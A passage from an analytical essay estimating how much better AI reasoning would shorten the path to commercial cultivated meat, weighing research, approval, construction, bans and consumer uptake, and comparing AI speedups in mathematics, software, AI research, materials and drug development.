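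Better test methods could save more time than faster paperwork. Singapore is funding research into ways of testing new foods for toxicity without animals, and the FDA is a member of one of the projects. If regulators accept such methods, a laboratory test might replace a longer animal study. Researchers first have to run experiments to show that the new tests are reliable.

### Approval, scale and money depend on each other

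Regulators want to see the commercial-scale process before they approve a product, and investors want to see an approval before they pay for that process. A company can't solve this problem by reasoning better, because regulators and investors make those decisions.

Someone can break the circle by accepting a risk. A regulator can approve a product based on pilot batches and review the process again when the company expands. A government or charity can pay for a shared plant. Investors can pay for construction before they know whether the product will be legal to sell.

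Believer's investors and builder took the last of these risks. Gray finished the plant about three months before the USDA's approval. If Believer had waited for that approval before starting 31 months of construction, the plant would have opened around June 2028. Building while it waited saved almost three years, but left the company owing money for a plant that had never brought in revenue.

The overlap also changes what a faster review is worth. Suppose a European company faces a 30-month approval and 31 months of construction.

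| | Approval takes 30 months | AI cuts approval to 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Construction waits for approval | 61 months | 49 months |
| Construction starts at the same time | 31 months | 31 months |

AI saves the full 12 months for a company that waits for the review to end before building. A company that builds during the review still finishes 18 months earlier than that, even though AI saves it no time. In this example, an investor willing to pay for construction early saves more time than AI does by speeding up the review.

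Shorter reviews would still make investors more willing to pay early, because they would find out sooner if the regulator refused approval. An AI that could reliably predict the regulator's decision would have the same effect. Investors might then fund construction and review at the same time, which would save far more time than the prediction took.

### Bans

Some governments have banned the sale of cultivated meat regardless of the safety evidence. The American bans below are those listed in Moulange and McAuliffe's June 2026 report.

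| State | Ban on sale |
|---|---|
| Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska | No end date |
| Indiana | Until 30 June 2027 |
| Texas | Until 1 September 2027 |
| South Dakota | Until 30 June 2031 |

These eight states have about 75 million people, or 21.5% of the American population. All except Texas also ban production. But GFI counts seven other states that declined to pass bans in 2025.

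Companies have challenged the bans in court. This also takes time, because the courts set the timetable however much AI helps the lawyers. Florida's governor signed the state's ban in May 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld it in March 2026. Upside and Wildtype are also challenging the Texas ban.

In Europe, Italy and Hungary ban the production and sale of cultivated meat, and Romania has proposed a ban. Italy may be unable to enforce its law because it failed to notify the European Union properly. Hungary went ahead with its ban even though the European Commission had found it unjustified.

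The larger risk for companies is the vote on each product. At least four member states representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block an approval, and abstentions count as votes against. Austria, France and Italy, which together have about 30% of the population, raised concerns about cultivated meat in a joint note in 2024, and 11 other countries supported it. If those three opposed a product, they would need only one or two more countries to block it. The note doesn't commit any government to voting against a product, but a product could be blocked even if its safety file were perfect.

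EU policymakers also agreed in March 2026 to reserve 31 terms, including "chicken" and "bacon", for conventional meat. Companies could still sell a cultivated "nugget", but they would have to explain what was in it without using the animal's name.

None of these laws stops a company elsewhere from building a plant or reaching price parity. They matter more for displacement, because people can't replace the meat they eat with a product that shops aren't allowed to sell.

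### Whether people would buy it

Many people are willing to taste cultivated meat, but fewer expect to buy it. In a GFI poll of American adults in June 2025, 30% said they were very or extremely likely to try a free sample, and another 29% were somewhat likely. Only 19% said they were likely to buy it, and another 25% were somewhat likely. In an Australian study, 26% would eat it regularly at home, while 69% weren't willing to eat it regularly.

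In a survey of consumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 59% said they wouldn't buy cultivated meat if it cost more than conventional meat.

To separate cultivated meat's reputation from its taste, researchers at the National University of Singapore gave everyone conventional chicken nuggets but told some people that the nuggets were cultivated. Those people accepted them less readily. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level for conventional chicken. This suggests that information can change attitudes, at least during one tasting. Moulange and McAuliffe judge from the wider evidence that change is more likely to be slow, and that people may need several good experiences with cultivated meat.

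Even if consumers accept cultivated meat, it might not replace conventional meat. Moulange and McAuliffe cite research in which largely the same people were interested in cultivated and plant-based meat. In another study, only about 9% of participants rejected plant-based meat but would buy cultivated meat. If that pattern holds in shops, some cultivated nuggets will replace soy nuggets rather than chicken nuggets.

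Better evidence may come from Upside, whose chief executive told Ataman that restaurants and other caterers can now buy its chicken for about the price of premium organic chicken. He expects the chicken to reach grocery stores in the "mid term". Researchers could then compare what households buy before and after it appears, but they would need many months of data to distinguish lasting changes from purchases made out of curiosity.

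## Combining the times into an estimate

To estimate how much sooner cultivated meat would arrive with vastly better reasoning, we need to know how long every stage would take with and without it. No published source gives all these durations. Moulange and McAuliffe are fairly confident that AI agents will speed up planning, analysis and coordination, but they have no good estimate even of how much research time these tasks take. Any total therefore mixes known durations with guesses. Starting with round, assumed numbers helps show which guesses matter.

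Suppose a company needs 40 research cycles of six weeks each, and half of each cycle is spent thinking and waiting. Research then takes 240 weeks, or 4.6 years. If better reasoning removes the thinking and waiting, each cycle takes three weeks, and if well-chosen experiments also cut the number of cycles to a third, research takes 40 weeks, or 0.77 years. This estimate is optimistic, since some of the waiting is for other people. AI speeds up the later stages less.

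| Stage (all numbers assumed) | Years without AI | Years with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4.6 | 0.77 | 6.0 |
| Pilot work | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Plant | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Approval | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Total | 11.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

A sixfold speedup in research becomes a twofold speedup overall. If research were instant, the other stages would still take 4.75 years, so by Amdahl's law the overall speedup would be 2.3. This would save only nine months more than the sixfold research speedup.

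Nobody has measured the share of each research cycle spent thinking, but it has little effect on the speedup of the whole project. If thinking took 25% of each cycle instead of half, research would go 4 times as fast and the whole project 1.9 times as fast. If it took 73%, the share that biomedical researchers reported for everything except running experiments, research would go 11 times as fast and the whole project 2.1 times as fast.

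### Replacing the guesses

The durations from the laboratory, building sites and regulators can replace many of these numbers. For research, counting attempts is more realistic than counting identical cycles. In one attempt, a company creates a cell line, adapts it to grow without serum and float freely, and finds a cheap medium for it.

| Task | Days without AI | Days with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
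| Create a cell line | 365 | 114 | Middle of the 6 to 18 months that GFI APAC gives; with AI, two candidates in succession (assumed) at the 57-day minimum |
| Adapt the cells | 72 | 27 | Eight steps cut to three, nine days each (assumed) |
| Optimise the medium | 112 | 32 | An eight-day test from a published routine; six days of planning and waiting per round, and eight rounds cut to four (assumed) |
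| One attempt | 549 | 173 | |

A cell line can pass every laboratory test and still produce too much ammonia or grow poorly in a larger vessel, so one attempt is unlikely to be enough. If a company needs three attempts without AI and two with it, research takes 4.5 years without AI and 0.9 years with it.

A pilot batch needs about 19 days of growth from a frozen vial. Assuming preparation and analysis add two weeks per batch, 16 batches in a row take 1.4 years. Better reasoning might remove one of those two weeks and six of the batches (also assumed), which would cut the total to 0.7 years.

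Approval takes 30 months, the typical time for a novel food in the European Union. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that AI could save 6 to 12 months, and subtracting the midpoint of that range leaves 21 months. A saving of that size is generous if AI contributes only better reasoning.

Construction takes 31 months without AI, as it did for Believer Meats, and 24 months with AI, as it did for Samsung Biologics. The 24-month figure is also generous. Trial runs are assumed to take six months without AI and four with it.

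Assume finally that investors wait for approval before they pay for the plant, so that no stages overlap.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Pilot batches | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Approval | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Construction | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Trial runs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The total is close to the first version's, but this only weakly confirms it, because the numbers of attempts and pilot batches are still guesses. The better reason to take the total seriously is that approval and construction, the stages with the best evidence, make up almost two thirds of the time that remains with AI.

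The choice of country changes the speedup only a little. The Unjournal's workshop notes put the European process at two to four years per application. If approval takes four years and AI shortens it by the same nine months, the speedup falls from 2.0 to 1.8. With Singapore's estimate of 9 to 12 months, and no help from AI on the approval, the speedup stays at 2.0, but the plant is running after 4.9 years instead of 5.7.

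### Changing the circumstances

The next table changes one circumstance at a time. The times run from the start of research to a working commercial plant whose product is legal to sell.

| Circumstance | Years without AI | Years with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Approval runs alongside construction | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Only the AI case has automated laboratories | 11.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
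| Raising money delays construction by two years | 13.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Capital is abundant | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| The first plant fails in both cases | 15.6 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| The first plant fails only without AI | 15.6 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

When approval runs alongside construction, building the plant takes longer than the review, so the nine months that AI cuts from the review don't shorten the total time. Going from today's cautious investors without AI to bold investors with AI gives a speedup of 2.9, but part of that comes from the change in investors.

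If automated laboratories let the company test both candidate cell lines at once and twice as many recipes per round, an attempt takes 100 days instead of 173. The speedup for research alone rises from 4.8 to 8.2, but the plant opens only about five months earlier.

Investors now put so little into the sector that the search for funds may well take longer than the assumed two years. In the abundant-capital case, the company can afford a second pilot tank and can build during the review. A commenter on *Cultivating hope* argues that if governments committed fully, reaching price parity would probably cost much less than the world has spent on solar power and electric vehicles, counting both research and factories. If so, governments could afford to provide this capital. Adding automated laboratories to the abundant-capital case reduces the time with AI to 3.2 years, of which construction and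 trial runs take 2.3.

Suppose the first plant can't reach the modelled cost, and the company has to find out why, redesign the process and build again. Assume diagnosis and redesign take a year without AI and three months with it. If AI prevents the failure, it saves 4.1 years, which is more than it saves on research. If AI instead leads an overconfident company to build too early, and only that plant fails, the speedup falls to 1.4.

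Nobody knows how often first plants fail. The Unjournal treats Believer's closure as one data point about the industry rather than a verdict on the company's cost model, since poor timing or management can ruin a company whatever its costs. If half of first plants failed without AI and a fifth failed with it, the average times would be 13.6 and 6.3 years, a 2.2-fold speedup.

When AI speeds up the research, a year's delay in approval grows from 9% of the total time to 17%. This supports Moulange and McAuliffe's advice to funders that work on regulation, politics and consumers may become relatively more important as AI shortens the technical work.

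### A range for each finish line

In this estimate, the laboratory process is ready when research ends, and sale becomes legal when regulators approve the pilot product. The estimate for displacement also assumes that investors watch the first plant for two years before they fund many more, that the new plants take as long to build and start as the first, and that researchers then need a year of sales data to see whether people buy less conventional meat. These steps add 6.1 years without AI and 5.3 with it.

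The ranges below come from a slow and a fast case for the times with AI. In the slow case, the company still needs three attempts, six months for each cell line and all 16 pilot batches. Approval gets six months shorter, but construction and trial runs take as long as they do without AI. In the fast case, the first cell line works, four pilot batches are enough and approval gets a year shorter.

| Finish line | Years without AI | Years with AI | Speedup |
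|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory process | 4.5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.0) | 4.8 (2.3 to 14) |
| Legal sale | 8.5 | 3.4 (2.1 to 5.1) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.0) |
| Commercial plant | 11.5 | 5.7 (4.4 to 8.2) | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) |
| Measurable displacement | 17.6 | 11.1 (9.8 to 14.3) | 1.6 (1.2 to 1.8) |

These ranges are not confidence intervals, because each case combines several assumptions that all shift the estimate in the same direction, and the times without AI stay fixed. The true range is wider for the last two rows, where many things unrelated to research can go wrong.

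A different assumption has the most influence on each finish line:

- For the laboratory process, it is the number of attempts that a company with AI still needs. One attempt gives a speedup of 9.5 and three give 3.2.
- For legal sale, it is how much research remains. If none does, the speedup is 1.6. If the company would need six attempts without AI and four with it, the speedup is 3.0.
- For the commercial plant, it is whether the first one works, which moves the speedup between 1.4 and 2.7.
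- For displacement, it is how long people take to change what they buy. Ten more years of slow adoption in both cases would lower the speedup to 1.3.

If the science is largely finished, as Friedrich thinks, the estimate can leave out the research stage. The plant then opens after 7.0 years without AI and 4.8 years with it, a speedup of about 1.5.

All of these times apply only if the project eventually succeeds. They don't measure how likely that is, which is what most published judgements are about.

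### A chain of odds is not a speedup

The 11% estimate in the March 2026 essay on AGI and cultivated meat comes from multiplying illustrative probabilities of 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for regulators, 40% for politics and 70% for consumers. According to the essay, some of these conditions may help each other while others conflict.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct if the five conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition, which is 40%, and it could be zero because the five chances of failure add up to 160%, enough to cover every possible future.

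A shared cause can raise the result a lot. For example, AI might transform institutions in half of all futures and leave them mostly unchanged in the other half.

| Condition | Institutions transformed | Institutions unchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators speed up | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Politics eases | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Consumers accept | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The averages match the essay's odds, but with the same odds for science and manufacturing, the chance that all five conditions hold is now 23%, twice as high as before. Nearly all of that 23% comes from the futures in which institutions change. If success in manufacturing instead alarmed farmers and lowered the odds on politics from 40% to 30%, the chance that all five hold would be 8.5%.

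The remedy is to make each probability conditional on the steps before it, for example by asking how likely political opposition is to ease once factories are producing cheap cultivated meat. Multiplying the probabilities is then valid whether or not the steps are independent.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* compares two shorter chains that do this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80% chance that cultivated meat gets developed and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farming, for a combined 56%. The essay uses the same 80% but gives only a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or another method without living animals, then supplies most of the world's meat, for a combined 32%. Both chains assume that transformative AI arrives, and the essay's chain also assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

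The author's reason for the lower figure is that robots, cheaper equipment and better biology would also make animal meat cheaper. If a year's supply of animal meat cost a rich person $10 and cultivated meat cost $10.25, or the other way round, that person would buy the one they preferred. This argument assumes robots and widespread abundance, not just better reasoning, but a weaker version applies to the estimate here. With AI, a company would lose almost six months if cheaper conventional meat forced it to make one extra attempt.

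None of these percentages is a speedup. The chain of five conditions treats each one as either met or unmet, although an unmet condition may only cause a delay. For example, if regulators don't speed up, the plant in the central estimate opens after 6.5 years instead of 5.7.

To turn one quantity into the other, one needs a deadline and the probability of success without AI. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year and AI makes everything S times as fast. A chance P of success by the deadline then becomes

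1 − (1 − P)^S

If P is 5%, a speedup of about 2.3 raises it to 11%. If P is 1%, reaching 11% takes a speedup of about 12. If P is already 11%, AI has made no difference. The 11% is therefore compatible with almost any speedup. Assuming a constant yearly chance is crude for a project with fixed stages, but a more realistic assumption would still need both missing numbers.

### Forecasts with a date

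Another post on the same forum, also from March 2026, estimates a more than 20% chance that, within the next 15 years or so, transformative AI will deliver a technical roadmap to cultivated meat that matches conventional meat on price, taste and convenience. The post argues that the main obstacles are scientific and engineering problems, that researchers can work on several of them in parallel, and that experiments give fairly quick feedback because the cells divide every 20 to 70 hours. According to the post, the work of building the factories and persuading people to eat the product would remain.

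A roadmap is close to the first finish line, the laboratory process, which takes 4.5 years even without AI in the estimate above. The forecast looks pessimistic by comparison, but it also accounts for the chances that transformative AI comes late and that the science fails. It is also consistent with the 95% for science in the chain of five, which assumes AGI exists. If the science has a 95% chance of success once AGI exists, the forecast requires only a 21% chance that AGI arrives early enough. The forecast of "more than 20%" is also only a lower bound.

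The Unjournal quotes a more optimistic forecast from an anonymous workshop participant, who expects the industry to reach or beat price parity within ten years. The participant bases this on the industry's progress with limited funding, and mentions companies that aim to use about 20 litres of medium per kilogram of meat at $0.10 to $0.20 per litre, which would put the medium at $2 to $4 per kilogram of meat. The participant doesn't mention AI in this argument. Ten years falls between the 9.0 and 11.5 years estimated for a plant without AI, so the forecast could be right even if AI contributed nothing.

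### If superintelligence removes the barriers

*The future will be weirder than that*, a reply to this way of thinking, argues that the only plausible futures are ones where AI progress slows down or superintelligent AI changes the world beyond recognition. On this view, AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, not just accelerate research. The March essay claimed that there was no obvious mechanism by which AGI would reverse the politics behind the bans. The reply counters that there is no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would keep any force once AGI exists.

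This is a largely fair criticism of forecasts, as is the similar objection to the March essay. But the choice between two futures leaves out the years in between, when AI might reason better than any expert while ministers still approve projects and builders still construct them. The reply asserts that such a period could not plausibly last long, but gives little evidence about its length.

If superintelligence abolished approval altogether and changed nothing else, the time with AI would fall from 5.7 years to 4.0, and the speedup would rise from 2.0 to 2.9. With unlimited money for a second pilot tank as well, the speedup would be 3.2. Most of the 5.7 years would remain even then, because the company would still have to grow cells and build a plant.

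The reply predicts far more than that. It describes AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people and could compress something like 500 years of technological progress into about five. That calculation assumes that progress speeds up as much as thinking does, which is the assumption under test. A hundredfold speedup would shrink the 11.5 years to 42 days, but at one doubling a day, it takes 57 days just to see how a new cell line behaves at production age.

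To meet that deadline, AI would have to find cells that divide much faster, or make meat without growing cells. According to the reply, an AI that could build self-replicating machines could easily make self-growing meat. Such machines may be possible, but people or AI would first have to develop and build them, which would also take time for experiments, failures and construction.

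## Checking the method against fields where AI is already at work

The estimate for cultivated meat assumes that better reasoning speeds up a project less when more of the work is physical. AI already does much of the thinking in several other fields, so we can check whether the speedups there follow this pattern. The fields below are ordered from the smallest share of physical work to the largest, but the order is a judgement because nobody has measured those shares.

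| Field | Physical work that remains | What AI has sped up most | Slowest step now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Running computers | Finding and checking proofs | Explaining the proofs to people |
| Software | Running computers | Writing code | Reviewing code, releasing it and finding users |
| AI research | Running experiments on scarce chips | Programming | Probably experiments and research judgement |
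| Materials | Making and testing each compound | Predicting which compounds are stable | Making them and finding a use |
| Drug development | Laboratory tests and years of human trials | Finding a candidate molecule | Human trials |

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

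Alpöge's proof was written from the start in a form that a computer could check. Volunteers checked it in about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, which experts had vetted beforehand, and several separately written programs then checked the logic. Referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were still only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then took until 2014 to turn that proof into a form that a computer could check.

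The search for a proof can also be very fast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A single agent would need about 100 years to work that many hours. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that Lean played a major role in both OpenAI's project and a rival one by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge.

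We can't calculate a speedup for either problem, because nobody knows when mathematicians would have solved it without AI. The Riemann hypothesis has gone 167 years without a proof, so the speedup there could be enormous.

People need much longer to explain the proof than computers need to check it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November, but at 76,000 lines it is still far too long for most people to read.

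Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof, has yet to recognize this one. The institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. AI can't shorten that wait, though mathematicians who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true already have their answer.

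### Software

Software development involves as little physical work as mathematics, so a simple version of the prediction is that AI would speed it up by a similarly large amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

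| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Line counts probably exaggerate the gain, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job, but that doesn't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to reviewing changes and managing releases, which people still do.

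The gain shrinks further after release. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, though only slightly in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Similarly, a cultivated meat plant could work without measurably displacing conventional meat.

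Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. In the earlier two-input example, that elasticity limited the total gain to 1.26, no matter how much thinking the AI supplied. Their model has more stages and different weights, so it is partly a coincidence that 1.26 is close to the measured 1.3, but both figures show that extra code helps little when the people who handle it can't work faster.

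Reviewing code is mental work, so this bottleneck isn't physical. With vastly better reasoning, AI could do much of the reviewing if companies trusted it to. The 30% therefore measures what the tools have achieved within current working practices, and it may be too low even for that. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

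### AI research

AI researchers depend on a physical input, computing power. To test an idea, they usually have to train or run a model on expensive chips, which each company has in limited supply. The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen people.

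METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

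*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the overall speedup is twofold, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8-fold. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

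A calculation by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows how a large gain in programming could shrink to this size. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

researcher speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs computing power. With a formula that Kwa takes from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and the amount of computing power held constant, this becomes

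overall speedup = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

The match with METR's figure is only weak evidence for the formula, since Kwa was estimating the effect of coding tools in the spring, before much of the period METR studied. The GitHub data are also a reason for caution about the first step. If it held, those developers would have produced about four times as much useful work (the square root of 17.3), but their releases rose by only 30%. Kwa acknowledges that some of the extra code may be verbose or barely useful, and prefers a central estimate of about 2.5 for the researcher speedup.

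Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers are working. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally in finding better algorithms, the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If Cotra is right, researchers are working about ten times as fast, but overall progress has only doubled its pace.

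Even a doubling is more than the weak-link examples might suggest. Cotra and Kwa use a formula with an elasticity of 1, in which extra thinking always helps. Under Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, unlimited thinking could at most double the rate at which algorithms improve, which is the bottom of the range Cotra needs. METR's estimate is therefore some evidence that thinking can replace more of the physical input in AI research than Amdahl's law allows, for example if researchers learn more from each experiment or run smaller ones.

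It's less clear what now limits progress most. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One candidate is research judgement. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

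Computing power is also an easier physical limit to relax than cell doubling time, since Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year.

### Materials

Chemists can now predict new materials much faster than they can make them. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted about 381,000 new stable crystals. At the time of publication, other laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures.

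Robots help with the rest, but not enough to keep up. In 2023 the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need more than 400 years to make 381,000 compounds. A hundred laboratories would need just over four years, so money could solve much of this problem if the remaining compounds were as easy to make as the first 41.

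Identifying what the robots have made is a separate difficulty. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had found no new materials. They argued that in many cases it had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. If they are right, the fast part of the process produced candidates that were neither new nor correctly identified.

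A stable compound also isn't necessarily useful. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in Nature in 2025, generates crystals intended to have a chosen property. Its developers had one made, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They aimed for a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. That is a good result for a first attempt, but the compound is still far from being a product.

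Searches that start from a use look more promising. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described CRESt, a system that combines AI with robots. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions, ran 3,500 tests, and found a fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium. The robots tested every promising idea, so the number of useful results depended on how many tests they could run and how well the AI chose them. A fuel-cell maker would still need to show that the catalyst lasts for years.

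### Drug development

Physical steps make up a larger share of drug development than of the other fields, because people have to take a drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) gives typical times for each stage.

| Stage | Typical years |
|---|---|
| From a target in the body to a candidate molecule | 4.5 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 |
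| Phase I, mainly safety | 1.5 |
| Phase II, first evidence that the drug works | 2.5 |
| Phase III, large trials | 2.5 |
| Approval | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate, a third of the typical time. If every later stage took as long as usual, that would shorten total development time from 13.5 years to 10.5, a speedup of about 1.3. Even if the candidate had been found instantly, the speedup would be only 1.5.

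The later stages have taken about as long as usual. Insilico named the candidate in February 2021. It announced the start of Phase III in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026), and in September 2026 it announced that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Getting from candidate to Phase III therefore took about five and a half years, compared with five in the typical schedule.

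Rentosertib's Phase II results, which Nature Medicine published in 2025, were encouraging. The trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could exhale an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could exhale 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than twenty patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico needs the larger trial to find out whether the benefit is real and lasts.

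AI could save more time by preventing failures, such as that of a cultivated meat company's first plant, than by finding candidates sooner. The evidence from drug development is mixed so far. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers the AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, which is better than the industry average, but in Phase II only 4 of 10 did, which is about average. One likely reason is that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates, but Phase II also tests whether the target matters in the disease, which existing data often can't show.

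More recent results are also mixed. In May 2025 the American company Recursion dropped a drug it had selected with AI to treat a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up failed to confirm improvements seen on earlier scans. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported success in Phase III trials for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists had designed with physics simulations and machine learning.

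Quicker ways to measure a drug's effect might shorten trials. TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) reports one such measure, a change in biological age, from a rentosertib trial. If that change reliably predicted better health years later, researchers could learn sooner whether a drug works. But they would first have to follow patients for those years to confirm that it does.

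### How far the pattern holds

The two ends of the list fit the prediction. AI has transformed work on some mathematical problems, while drug developers still wait years for trial results. The middle fits less well, because AI research involves more physical work than software development but seems to have gained more. Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. METR examined one leading company with access to its own best models in late 2026, while Demirer and colleagues averaged over ordinary developers and several generations of tools. The studies also used units that aren't comparable, points on a benchmark index and software releases.

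Another explanation is that AI's effect on a field depends on how easily answers can be checked, rather than on how much of the work is physical. Lean can verify a proof automatically. A software change often needs a person's judgement, a material has to be made and measured, and a drug has to be tested in hundreds of patients. Ease of checking explains the result for software better than the physical share of the work does. For cultivated meat, the two explanations mostly lead to the same predictions, since the only way to check a cell line or a medium is to grow cells. The predictions differ for regulatory review, where much of the checking consists of people reading documents. If AI's effect depends on easy and trusted checking, AI could save more time there than an estimate that holds institutions fixed allows.

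Selective reporting probably makes the fast fields look faster than they are. Companies announce the problems their AI solves but rarely list the ones it doesn't. Anthropic did disclose an attempt in August 2026 in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt produced a partial result worth publishing. An average speedup for mathematics would have to include all the unsuccessful attempts, even those on obscure problems. Similarly, much of the news about AI-designed drugs comes from the companies that sell them.

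A delay in the evidence has the opposite effect on the slow fields. The drugs now reaching Phase III came from the AI of about 2020, while the proofs of November 2026 came from the AI of that month. Today's systems may be much better at choosing targets, and if so, fewer of their drugs will fail in Phase II. On the typical schedule, a candidate chosen in late 2026 would finish Phase II around the end of 2031.

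## Applying the method to forecasts of AI-driven science

Amdahl's law also gives the largest share of a job that AI can leave untouched if a forecast speedup is to be possible. For a job to become S times as fast, all of it must take 1/S of the original time, including any part that AI doesn't touch. That part can therefore take up at most 1/S of the original time, which is 10% for a tenfold speedup and 1% for a hundredfold speedup.

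In the central estimate for cultivated meat, a commercial plant takes 11.5 years without AI, so a tenfold speedup would cut that to about 14 months. Even in the fast case, the biology, pilot batches and trial runs take 11 months, which would leave less than three months to get regulatory approval and build the plant. Anyone who expects a tenfold speedup must therefore be thinking of a milestone earlier than a commercial plant, or expect construction and regulatory approval to become enormously faster too.

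### A century of biology in ten years

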